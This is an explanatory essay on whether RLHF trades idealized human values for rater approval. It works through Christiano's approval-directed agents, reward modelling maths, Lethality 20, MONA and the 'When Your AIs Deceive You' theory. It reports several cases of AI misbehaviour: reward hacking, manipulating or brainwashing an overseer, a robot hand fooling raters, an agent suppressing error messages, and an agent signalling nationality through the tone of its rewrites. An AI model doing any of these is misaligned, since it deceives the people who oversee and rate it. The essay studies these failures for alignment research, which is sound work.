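# Does learning from human ratings give up on learning human values? The case against RLHF and the replies

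## What are idealized values, and how does preference feedback work?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will pick, and further training pushes the system toward answers that the second model scores highly. AI companies adopted RLHF to turn language models, which are first trained to predict the next word in internet text, into assistants that follow instructions.

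Before RLHF existed, some writers on AI safety had the more ambitious goal of a powerful AI that acts on idealized values, meaning what a person, or humanity as a whole, would want with fuller information, clearer thinking and time to reflect. Ratings and idealized values are easy to confuse because both are called "human preferences". A rating is a judgment someone made at a particular time, whereas an idealized value is a claim about what that person would want under conditions that may never come about.

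### Idealized values

The best-known version of the idea comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety. He imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. It is "extrapolated" because the AI infers what people would want under those conditions from what they are like now. "Coherent" means that the AI should act only where many of those extrapolated people strongly agree, though less agreement is needed to prevent something than to steer the world into one specific future. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI is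 supposed to stop and call a programmer.

Paul Christiano, first author of the paper that made RLHF popular, distinguishes two readings of "an AI that learns what I want" in his Arbital essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. An ambitious value learner works out what is good all things considered. It learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough that it could keep pursuing them after the person's death, and it might take steps the person would never have thought of. A narrow value learner works out what the person is trying to do now. It learns that the user wants an appointment on Tuesday and would rather not inconvenience anyone, or wants a bug fixed without new ones appearing, and it corrects only errors the user would recognize as errors.

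Christiano thought the ambitious version would be very hard. People give inconsistent answers even to simple questions about weighing their own welfare against other people's, and the AI would have to extend those answers to population ethics and to technologies nobody has seen. He also granted that the narrow version might not be enough, since a sufficiently clever machine will make far better plans than humans do, and people will want to use them.

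Christiano argued that narrow value learning could achieve more than it seems to. "Staying in effective control of my AI systems" and "understanding better what I want" are short-term goals that a narrow learner could learn and serve. It could also help a person deliberate with fewer mistakes, and the person's own conclusions would then supply the larger values. People might even carry out very sophisticated plans with AI assistants that served only their immediate aims. Christiano noted that these arguments resemble the case for approval-directed agents, which pick the action they predict their overseer would rate highest after long consideration. He admitted that nobody yet understood well how narrow value learning relates to the control of superintelligent systems.

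### Where ratings fall on Gabriel's ladder

Ambitious and narrow are the two ends of a range, and the philosopher Iason Gabriel described options between them. His paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) lists six things an AI could align with and raises a difficulty for each.

| Target | What the AI acts on | Gabriel's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The order, taken literally | King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
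| Expressed intentions | What the person meant by the order | The person may be misinformed, irrational or bent on harm |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behavior shows they prefer | People choose things that hurt them, want to restrict others, and lower their hopes to fit bad circumstances |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | A well-informed person can still have terrible ends |
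| Interests | What is objectively good for the person | Stealing may be in my interest, and I am still not entitled to steal |
| Values | What the AI morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | Which values, and who chooses them? |

Idealized values sit around the fourth rung, though Yudkowsky's version sits higher because it includes people's wish to be better than they are. Ratings sit between the second and third rungs. The clearest evidence comes from the paper that brought RLHF to instruction-following assistants, in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's InstructGPT models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* discusses Gabriel's list and, for simplicity, places its own work at "inferred user intention". The person inferring was a paid rater, who had usually not written the prompt and had to guess what its author wanted.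 The rater's choice was then used in training. That choice is closer to a revealed preference, a record of behavior from which a model infers what someone wants.

The ladder does not show that higher rungs are better targets. Gabriel went beyond informed preferences and argued that the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could each endorse. So a critic who faults RLHF for missing idealized values still has to show that they are the right target.

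### RLHF step by step

The standard modern recipe for learning from preferences goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The team trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs, and wanted to teach them behavior that a person can recognize but cannot demonstrate or write a formula for, such as a backflip. Contractors watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better, taking three to five seconds per pair on average. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach the backflip. The team used comparisons because, in some of the tasks, people found them easier to give than absolute scores.

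Ouyang and colleagues did the same with text. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to prompts. OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 language model on these examples, and the contractors then ranked four to nine of the resulting model's answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the roughly 33,000 prompts in this part of the data yielded many pairs.

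*Fit a reward model.* The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

A and B are two responses to the same prompt. P is the predicted probability that a rater picks A, and r(A) and r(B) are their rewards. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and e is a constant, about 2.718.

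Suppose a user asks what inflation is. Response A is short and clear and has a reward of 2.0, and response B rambles and has a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model predicts that raters will pick A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 82% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices more probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice, which here is 0.20 if the rater picks A and 1.70 if the rater picks B.

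Only the difference between rewards matters, so rewards of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82 percent. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other. A reward reflects what raters pick but not why they pick it, just as an Elo rating reflects a player's wins but not the beauty of their play.

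*Train the policy.* The policy, written π, is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the policy π, and E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of those responses. π_base is the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of π(y|x) / π_base(y|x), and it equals zero when the policy and the starting model are identical. β is the optimization pressure. When β is large, the penalty for moving away is small and training puts more weight on reward. The notation follows Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Ouyang and colleagues multiply the penalty by their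 β instead of dividing by it, so in their paper a large β means weak pressure.

The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(β × reward), then rescales the results so that they total 1. If the two explanations of inflation were the only possible responses, and the starting model produced A 30 percent of the time, the trained policy would produce A about 66 percent of the time with β = 1, 90 percent with β = 2, and over 99 percent with β = 4. Strong optimization therefore makes the policy almost always produce A, even though 18 percent of raters would have picked B.

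The penalty term is included because language models trained by reinforcement learning without it often drift into nonsensical text that happens to score well. At β = 1, a policy that always answered A would have a higher average reward than the mixture, 2.0 against 1.49. But its penalty for moving away from the starting point would be so much larger that its total would be lower, 0.80 against 1.22.

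The recipe worked, judged by raters' preferences. Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size) to answers from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When a task gave the model all the information it needed, as in summarizing, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Any case against RLHF has to account for these results, including the evidence that training on approval also made the model somewhat more truthful, at least where raters could check.

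### The charge and its four parts

The charge is that RLHF replaced the values people would hold on reflection with a prediction of what certain raters approve of when asked, and then optimized hard against that prediction. Yudkowsky raised a similar worry in 2004, when he gave as an example of failure an AI with a "reward button" that people press when the AI pleases them. The modern charge combines four complaints, and fixing one may leave the others unresolved.

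One objection to RLHF is that a reward model predicts what people choose, which is different from what is good. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a ranking is descriptive data, a record of which output somebody clicked in some context, and that no amount of such data amounts to a standard of what is good. This argument is philosophical and needs no experiment, and it would hold even if the raters were wise and the reward model predicted their choices perfectly. It leaves open how much approval and goodness differ in practice, and for a question about inflation they may hardly differ.

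Critics object that RLHF learns from the wrong people, and they can quote its developers in support. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". The raters were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Although they followed instructions the researchers had written, they agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time.

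One objection to preference feedback is that raters judge an answer at the wrong moment, before it has had any consequences. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) holds that feedback gathered during an interaction favors whatever earns immediate approval over what users would endorse after acting on the answer. This is a premise that motivates the paper's new method, not a finding. The three-to-five-second judgments of 2017 are weak support, since they concerned clips of a second or two. The InstructGPT work offers stronger support. Its raters marked outputs as potentially harmful or not for a while, but the researchers dropped the question because it took too much speculation about how anyone would use the output.

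Preference feedback may change a model only superficially. The training objective contains prompts, responses, rewards and the distance from the starting model, but no term for whatever inside the model produces the responses. Two models that answer every training prompt identically get the same score, even if one of them would behave differently on other prompts. The objective permits a shallow change but doesn't require one, so only experiments on trained models can settle which kind took place.

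In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) made the first thorough attempt to sort these complaints by whether better engineering could meet them. They called a problem tractable if improved methods could address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. By a count of their appendix, 13 problems are tractable and 10 are fundamental.

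They classed finding representative raters as a tractable problem and representing a diverse society with a single reward function as a fundamental one. They also classed as fundamental the reward hacking that follows from optimizing an imperfect proxy, where a model scores well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. They noted that reward models reflect "human approval instead of human benefit". But they conceded that the line between the two classes is not sharp. They also said that the problem of the single reward function belongs to AI alignment in general more than to RLHF, which should make people hesitate to hold it against RLHF in particular.

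That survey is dated. Its examples are GPT-4, Bard and Llama 2, and training methods have changed since. Direct preference optimization, a method from 2023, adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. *CAMEL* (2026) describes how the sources of feedback have also expanded from human raters to AI judges and models that criticize their own answers against written principles. These changes affect some of the four complaints more than others. AI judges change who does the rating, but direct preference optimization starts from the same kind of pairwise choices as before. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still classifies any objective of this type as a proxy built from a finite number of comparisons.

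## Was approval chosen over idealized values on purpose?

Christiano chose approval deliberately and published his reasons in the Arbital essay *Approval directed agents* (2014), before the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons. He observed that most people thinking about AI safety assumed a machine that pursues goals and asked how to make those goals agreeable to people. He proposed instead an agent that picks actions by how a person would judge them.

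His reasons only partly apply to RLHF. He had in mind the approval of someone who had thought about an action for hours with plenty of help. RLHF learns from judgments that contractors actually gave, with whatever time and knowledge they had.

### Arthur and Hugh

The essay calls the agent Arthur and its human overseer Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In the easiest version to picture, Arthur contains a system that can answer questions in ordinary language. For each action, Arthur asks this system what score from 0 to 1 Hugh would give if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

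Christiano accepted that this design limits the quality of Arthur's decisions to Arthur's ability or Hugh's, whichever is lower. When playing chess, for example, Arthur makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. This raises the question of why Hugh wouldn't just do the work himself.

One reason is that Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate each action instead of asking him, so Hugh can oversee many agents at once without being present. The imagined Hugh can also think about each decision for far longer than the real one could, with the help of powerful computers, assistants and even hindsight. He can judge smaller decisions, too. In chess, he might rate each choice of which line of play to examine next, rather than each move, and billions of well-judged small choices could add up to a player much stronger than Hugh. Arthur could also help Hugh become a better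 overseer, or could itself oversee a more powerful successor, an idea that Christiano later developed into iterated amplification.

### The case for judging actions

Christiano meant approval as a route toward something like idealized values, not a rejection of them. He thought the most credible proposals for a powerful agent's goals were ones that describe how to find out what is good, an approach the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "indirect normativity". But he saw a practical problem with judging outcomes directly. The overseer must be able, at least in principle, to evaluate the entire future of the universe, an ability the AI systems people were about to build didn't require. He preferred to start with simple agents and simple overseers and improve both together. He expected this process to converge on the desired result, as long as the early overseers approved of better overseers and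 could recognize them, but he did not prove that it would.

The first advantage Christiano claimed was that nobody has to commit to a final goal. If engineers give a machine the wrong goal, it may never correct the mistake. The same is true of subtler choices, such as the machine's decision theory, its starting probabilities or its treatment of infinite quantities. When an approval-directed agent meets a situation nobody foresaw, it does what its overseer would most approve of, so people can put off the decision until then. About a year later, in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano added that nobody has to express human values as a single numerical function. And if the best available decision theory recommended something repugnant, the overseer would disapprove of acting on it.

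Arthur can also correct its own design, including how it reasons and even who oversees it, when Hugh would approve of the change, and it will look for flaws in itself if Hugh wants it to. If a user tells such a machine to switch off, it does so if the user would rate that more highly, even when it calculates that staying on would serve the user better. Christiano also borrowed an example from Yudkowsky, in which an AI considers taking its user's brain apart to learn all it can about the user's wishes. Christiano said that an AI wouldn't need to be a genius to predict that the user will object. He conceded that a cautious reasoner should be able to doubt its own reasoning, and that approval-direction leaves this puzzle unsolved by passing the job to the human.

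Christiano's third claim was that the design fails gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates proposals after only a glance, Arthur behaves half-heartedly, and people soon notice. By contrast, a machine with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from anyone who might fix it.

This claim is convincing for apathy but less so for other faults. If Hugh consistently mistakes confidence for accuracy, Arthur will produce confident answers that please him. Christiano made an exception for cases where Hugh "deliberately approved" of actions that concealed the mistake. But Hugh can also approve of such actions unintentionally, because the concealment works on him.

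### The diamond and the two boxes

The argument most relevant to idealized values is the one Christiano calls "accessibility" in his later essay. Suppose an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. With long enough reflection, people could work out which. But for an approval-directed AI to choose well, the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given what the AI knows and how long it has to think.

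If the AI's evidence gives a 70 percent chance that the diamond is in box A, an overseer with the same evidence and at least as much time to think will favor box A too. The AI can then choose as well by predicting the overseer's verdict as by predicting where the diamond is. The volition of Yudkowsky's Fred depended on where the diamond really was, whereas Christiano's overseer needs only the AI's evidence about the boxes.

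Judging a whole future by how much people would like it on reflection would mean evaluating billions of years of history and worlds as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers. Christiano thought this would probably require people to become radically different and wiser, and to settle every open question about what they value. But to judge one action well enough to guide an AI, he wrote, he needs to know "everything that AI system knows — and nothing more".

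People can actually carry out reflection this modest with help from AI systems, and engineers can use the verdicts as training data. Christiano wrote that this took the scheme from "very speculative" to "something we could literally build today". RLHF also trains on people's verdicts, and this is the closest link between it and his early proposal.

The accessibility argument, however, requires the overseer to have the same knowledge as the AI, and ordinary raters often don't. Someone comparing two medical answers usually has much less medical knowledge than a model trained on a vast medical literature. Christiano recognized this gap and called it a key question whether AI assistants could help people understand everything their AI systems "understand". Until they can, the argument supports approval from a well-informed overseer, but supports an ordinary rating only to the extent that the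 rater has the relevant knowledge.

### Why the best action should not always get the top rating

Even a well-informed Hugh can go wrong if he rates by a bad rule. In the 2014 essay, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur puts the chance of collapse at 1 percent and believes Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0.

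The 1 goes to the best action, which is crossing if the bridge will hold and turning back if it will collapse. Arthur's expected rating for crossing is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0, or 0.99. The expected rating for turning back is 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh's rule rewards the action most likely to turn out best, however bad the unlikely outcome would be.

Christiano suggested two fixes. Hugh can give the top rating to whatever action was best given what Arthur knew, so crossing without knowing that the bridge is safe gets a poor rating even if the bridge holds. Or he can make the ratings reflect the stakes, with a very bad rating for driving into a collapse and a small penalty for needless caution. The table shows the ratings under each rule, with 0.995 as an illustrative rating for needless caution.

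| Hugh's rule | Crossing, if the bridge holds / collapses | Turning back, if the bridge holds / collapses | Expected rating for crossing | Expected rating for turning back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for what turns out best, 0 for the rest | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 for what was best given Arthur's knowledge | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ratings that reflect the stakes | 1 / 0 | 0.995 / 1 | 0.99 | 0.995 |

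The penalty for caution has to be very small. If Hugh gave needless caution 0.95 instead of 0.995, the expected rating for turning back would be about 0.95, and Arthur would cross. An agent that maximizes expected ratings weighs risks sensibly only if the ratings correctly reflect how good or bad the consequences are. Christiano thought Hugh should probably use both repairs, and that this would be easier if Hugh understood what possibilities Arthur was considering.

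Pairwise comparisons can reproduce the original mistake because they record which option raters preferred but not by how much. Suppose raters compared crossing with turning back in 100 cases, knowing each time whether the bridge had held, and picked crossing in 99 of them. The Bradley–Terry formula would give crossing a reward about 4.6 points higher, since σ(4.6) is about 0.99, and training would push the policy toward crossing. Raters can avoid this by judging each answer on what the model could have known, but the format doesn't require it.

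### Three designs that people call "optimizing for approval"

An argument against one kind of approval-seeking machine may not apply to another. Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate each individual action if he thought it over carefully, and Arthur gains nothing by changing what the real Hugh will later say.

A machine that maximizes approval *as actually given* is more dangerous. It looks for any course of events that ends with a high rating, whether that involves doing good work, deceiving the rater, or seizing the device that records the ratings. Yudkowsky's AI with a reward button is an example.

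RLHF resembles Arthur in some ways. A learned predictor of human judgment scores each output, and a chatbot trained on single answers gets no reward for what happens afterward. But the predictor learns from actual ratings instead of considered ones. Arthur also, by definition, chooses actions by consulting a prediction of approval, while the RLHF objective does not specify how the policy arrives at its outputs.

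In 2014, Christiano worried about that last gap. He considered a search that treats possible agents as black boxes and keeps the ones that behave well in tests. He wrote that agents that maximized his reported approval in the tests need not do so in general, "any more than humans are reliable reproductive-fitness-maximizers", and concluded that such a search probably couldn't produce approval-directed agents. He later changed his mind and added a note to the essay saying that stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, probably could. He had also pointed out from the start that the problem affects any attempt to give a machine a particular goal, not just approval.

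### Would the agent brainwash its overseer?

Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, explained what approval-direction is meant to achieve by comparing it with the older problem of "wireheading", in which an agent tampers with its own reward instead of doing the task. *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) starts with a standard reinforcement learner, which predicts its reward and acts to make that reward large. Such an agent has an incentive to hack whatever supplies the reward. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading because it has a neat solution. The agent can evaluate its plans with its *current* utility function, the formula that scores outcomes. A plan to rewrite the formula so that it always returns a huge number then scores badly, because the current formula assigns no value to the change.

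The hard problem appears when the score depends on a person, because the agent can then manipulate that person instead of tampering with a formula. Approval-direction uses the same approach again, putting the human's judgment inside the process that evaluates plans.

In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes restates the comparison using a plan to brainwash the overseer, Hugh. Suppose that after the brainwashing, Hugh would give everything the top rating of 1. An agent that maximizes future ratings would favor the plan. An agent that asks the present Hugh to rate the plan gets a score close to 0, because people generally don't want to be brainwashed. This agent drops the plan, and engineers don't need to write a rule against brainwashing or list every other form of manipulation in advance.

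Demski noted that this solution brings two new problems. The agent can't consult a real person about every plan, so it needs a learned model of the person, and somebody has to trust that model. The agent must also compete with systems that plan ahead freely. Demski expected such fixes to lead to further patches "on a higher level", and offered the comparison to organize the options, not to prove that approval-direction is safe.

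The argument is also weaker when applied to RLHF. It depends on Hugh judging the plan before it has affected him, but a rater judges an answer after reading all of it, when it may already have influenced them.

### What Christiano conceded

Christiano acknowledged this weakness in *Abstract approval-direction*. Training a system on reward signals, he wrote, creates incentives to manipulate those signals. In his scheme the incentives affect only the actions that the system shows to a human, which is better than affecting everything it does. But training would still shape those actions "so that merely viewing them will distort the human's judgment". He reported that some researchers considered this a deal-breaker.

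Christiano also conceded that the reflection would be limited, because overseers who have to produce real training data can't think for a thousand imagined years. He had in mind interactions of about a week between people and existing AI systems, and he called it a "big open question" whether these would inform people well enough to judge an AI's decisions.

But he didn't regard longer reflection as clearly better. He warned in the earlier essay that very long reflection might change a person's priorities. They might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that they live in a simulation. A person's judgment after a few hours at a desk under normal conditions is easier to predict and less likely to drift from their priorities. This is a reason to prefer considered approval to highly idealized values, even if both were equally easy to build, but not a reason to prefer a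 snap judgment to a few hours of thought.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, analyzed and tested a method closely related to Christiano's idea. It trains an agent only on the reward for its current step, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. They proved that such an agent, unlike one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, has no incentive to control later rewards, so it has no motive to set up a trick now that earns reward several steps later. But the agent can still gain by making a human rater *think* that the current step will be useful later. The method therefore can't cure sycophancy (flattery or agreement at the expense of accuracy), because flattering someone takes only one step.

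Farquhar and colleagues also found that the overseer's approval must not depend on outcomes. In one experiment, a language model agent rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. When a language model rated only the rewriting step, the agent left nationality out of its decisions. When the approval was instead based on scoring the loan decision that a frozen copy of the agent made from the rewritten text, the agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrites.

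However, an overseer who judges actions by foresight can reject good ones. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played its now-famous Move 37, which experts at first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues think the move would have been difficult, if not impossible, for an agent trained with their method to learn, and they don't recommend the method for present systems.

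### Persuasive plans that are bad

Critics can grant that an approval-directed agent won't attack its overseer and still object that it will choose whatever plan *looks* best. Stuart Armstrong developed this objection in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), inspired by an earlier proposal of Christiano's. He considers a search through every possible future for the one that does best under human inspection. Armstrong calls the likely winner a "marketing world", one optimized in every detail to impress the inspector. It needn't contain any hidden evil, but optimizing so heavily for appearance leaves little room to make the world actually good. Armstrong compares a world of independently happy people with a world of puppets that someone can make appear to feel anything. If an inspector scores both for visible happiness, the puppet world will probably score higher.

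A large search can mislead the inspector even if nobody intends to deceive, because the more options there are, the more likely it is that one of them impresses the inspector for the wrong reasons. Armstrong proposes searching less, either by accepting the first option that is good enough or by choosing only among the outcomes of 25 important yes-or-no decisions. Those decisions give about 33 million futures, few enough that a marketing world is unlikely to be among them, provided that none of the decisions brings in a machine that itself optimizes for passing inspection.

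Christiano's focus on small actions gives some protection, because a choice about which chess line to examine next leaves much less room for persuasion than a long business plan. He also hoped that Arthur's internal steps could be approval-directed, so that Arthur would never look for errors in Hugh's judgment, since Hugh wouldn't approve of that search. RLHF has no such internal safeguard. Its penalty for moving away from the starting model limits the search, but strong optimization can overcome that limit. Suppose the starting model would offer a persuasive bad plan once in 10,000 answers and an honest plan otherwise, and the bad plan's reward is 5 points higher. The best policy weights each answer by e^(β × reward), where a higher β means stronger optimization, so the bad plan's odds of 1 to 9,999 grow by a factor of e^(5β). It would make up about 1.5 percent of answers at β = 1 and about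 69 percent at β = 2. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models learn to mislead their raters.

### Pride as an example of approval-direction

Byrnes defends Christiano's idea of approval-direction but rejects the training methods Christiano built around it, including iterated amplification. He doesn't think those methods could produce a system powerful enough to matter, and his 2026 post tries to separate approval-direction from them. His evidence comes from ordinary human psychology.

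Byrnes describes a man called Alex who takes pride in being honest and greatly admires someone, also called Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, and could perhaps get it by tricking Hugh into believing that Alex is honest. Although the trick would impress Hugh later, Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by it while he is still considering it, so the plan feels bad to him and he tends to drop it. The imagined Hugh plays the same role as the current overseer in Demski's comparison. Byrnes attributes the good feeling behind such pride to "Approval Reward", a hypothesized part of the brain's inborn reward system.

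If Byrnes is right about Alex, generally intelligent minds can work by something like approval-direction at least some of the time, which the thought experiments of 2014 could not establish. The example is still weak evidence about machines. Byrnes grants that Alex might deceive Hugh anyway if other motives outweighed his pride. Alex also acts on his *belief* about what Hugh values, which may be wrong. A commenter on the post similarly objected that nothing would correct an imagined approval that had drifted away from what is actually good.

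Both of Demski's problems also remain. An AI working on advanced nanotechnology might consider an idea that its human supervisor has never heard of, and a learned imitation of that supervisor would have no basis for rating it. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether the comparison with pride offers a way around these problems, or a path to safe AI at all. He told commenters that he has no plan for building such a system, and that he studies cases like Alex's to understand how motivation works.

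## What does a model learn when raters make predictable mistakes?

A model trained with RLHF can inherit its raters' mistakes, just as Arthur inherits Hugh's. The best-known statement of this worry is item 20 of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons he expects advanced AI to kill everyone.

### Lethality 20

The item is a single paragraph. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human raters make systematic errors, meaning errors that a short description can predict.
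2. The best predictor of ratings therefore predicts the errors too, so a model that learns faithfully from feedback learns "an unfaithful description of human preferences".
3. Some possible outputs earn high ratings only because people misjudge them, or because the outputs manipulate or overpower the people doing the rating.
4. A system that maximizes ratings hard enough will find those outputs.
5. So a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximized what raters reward would kill them.

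Yudkowsky states the first two premises and the conclusion outright. The other two premises are mostly implicit, but he supports them in item 18, where he points out that an AI can also get a high reward by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the people who give it.

The first premise is easy to accept. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023) is a dialogue about item 20 between Eli Tyre and the alignment researcher John Wentworth. A commenter on it gives the example of asking people the most we should spend to save one child from dying of leukemia. Most will say there is no limit. No health service could act on that answer, and anyone who knows that people like to sound caring can predict it.

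In item 20, Yudkowsky argues that a perfect maximizer of ratings would be fatal, but he doesn't predict that RLHF will create one. He argues in item 16 that training a system on an exact objective doesn't produce a system that pursues that objective. He doesn't propose idealized values as an alternative target, either. In item 24, he calls a system built on coherent extrapolated volition unworkable on a first try, because what it would have to learn is too complex. Item 20 is therefore an argument against ratings as a final target, but it doesn't show that a better target was available.

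### Why more ratings remove only some errors

The argument depends on raters' mistakes being systematic. Suppose raters compare two answers to a factual question, where A is right and B is wrong. In one case, the raters are careless, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of picking B. In the other, B repeats a popular myth that 60 percent of raters believe. The table shows the chance that most raters pick B in each case.

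| Number of raters | Careless raters | Raters who share a myth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 11 | 8% | 75% |
| 101 | under 0.01% | 98% |

Careless mistakes matter less as more people vote, because careless raters rarely choose the same wrong answer often enough to outvote the careful ones. But when most raters believe the same myth, the majority chooses the same wrong answer, and more ratings make that result more certain.

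Training then strengthens whatever the majority picked. Four in ten raters in the second group knew that A was right, but with enough of the group's ratings, the Bradley–Terry formula gives B a reward about 0.41 points higher than A's. If the starting model gave the two answers equally often, the best policy would give B 60 percent of the time at an optimization pressure of β = 1, 84 percent at β = 4, and 98 percent at β = 10.

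Optimists can point out that neural networks tolerate a surprising amount of bad data. A network can learn to read handwritten digits even when wrong labels outnumber right ones twenty to one, provided the right label is still more common than any single wrong one. This is good evidence that models can learn despite careless raters, but it doesn't apply when most raters believe the same myth, because the most common answer is then wrong.

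### What raters cannot see

Raters also err predictably when they can't see something important. In an example OpenAI researchers presented in 2017 alongside their paper on learning from comparisons, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. It instead learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that people watching thought it was holding the ball. More raters looking through the same camera would have been fooled too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, cite the case as an example of raters choosing options that only appear to match what they want.

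The case is old, and the hand learned from scratch by trial and error, whereas a language model starts from an enormous amount of human text. The case shows that the failure can happen, but it gives little evidence of how often it happens in a modern assistant.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a general theory of such cases. In its model, the AI sees everything relevant, while the rater sees only part of it, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about what happened and tends to prefer the option with the higher expected value under that belief. Lang and colleagues call this assumption optimistic because real raters reason less well.

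Write G for the true value of a course of events, and G_obs for the value that the rater expects after seeing the observations. Ordinary RLHF learns G_obs, so it trains the policy to make events *look* good. The rater overestimates a course of events by G_obs − G when that number is positive, and underestimates it by G − G_obs when that one is. Lang and colleagues then define two ways in which a policy can go wrong, compared with the truly best policy:

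- *Deceptive inflation*: the rater overestimates the policy's results by more on average, and the policy looks better to the rater.
- *Overjustification*: the rater underestimates the policy's results by less on average, but the policy achieves less true value.

Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes but spends the whole hour on it. The advisor is better informed as a result, but the two of them have no time left to plan.

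Lang and colleagues proved that if the same events always produce the same observations, any policy that is best by RLHF's standard but not truly best must show at least one of these faults. The proof extends to direct preference optimization, so dropping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. "Deceptive" here means only that the policy causes false beliefs that raise its score, and doesn't imply intent.

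### The hidden error message

In one of their examples, an AI agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, which lets programs run calculations on a graphics chip. The agent can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with a command that suppresses error messages. The CUDA installation succeeds half the time, and a success looks the same in the log whether or not errors are suppressed. If the log has no message about CUDA, the rater thinks the agent is equally likely to have skipped the step or hidden a failure.

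If skipping counts as 0, the average errors in the paper imply that a hidden failure is worth −6. The table also uses −5 for a failure with a visible error message, an illustrative figure that fits the paper's results.

| If the installation fails | True value | Value in the rater's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| The error message appears | −5 | −5 |
| The agent has hidden the message | −6 | 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 0 = −3 |

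Hiding the message makes the outcome one point worse but makes it look two points better to the rater, so RLHF trains the agent to hide it. The rater therefore overrates each hidden failure by three points. Failures happen half the time, so the average overestimate is 1.5 points, as Lang and colleagues report.

A more suspicious rater would fix this. With these numbers, the agent no longer benefits from hiding failures once the rater is more than five-sixths sure that silence means a hidden failure. But suspicion can cause other problems. In a second example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a mathematics library. Whatever the rater believes, the best behavior is to install NumPy with the default log, which is silent when the installation succeeds. If the rater is 90 percent confident that silence means success, RLHF trains the agent to skip NumPy, because skipping guarantees silence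 and trying risks an error message. If the rater is only 10 percent confident, RLHF trains the agent to print a long log that the rater would rather not read, because otherwise it gets little credit for its work.

One reply is that engineers could build the rater's limited view into the training method. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. It produced the best policy in three of four test cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. In the CUDA example above, the agent still hid its errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so engineers can't learn from the ratings which kind of success the rater would prefer. The three successes are encouraging, but real raters differ from one another and nobody knows precisely what each of them believes. Lang and colleagues also suggest letting people question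 the AI about what it did. That would address the rater's limited view more directly, if people could rely on the answers.

### When the measured reward keeps rising

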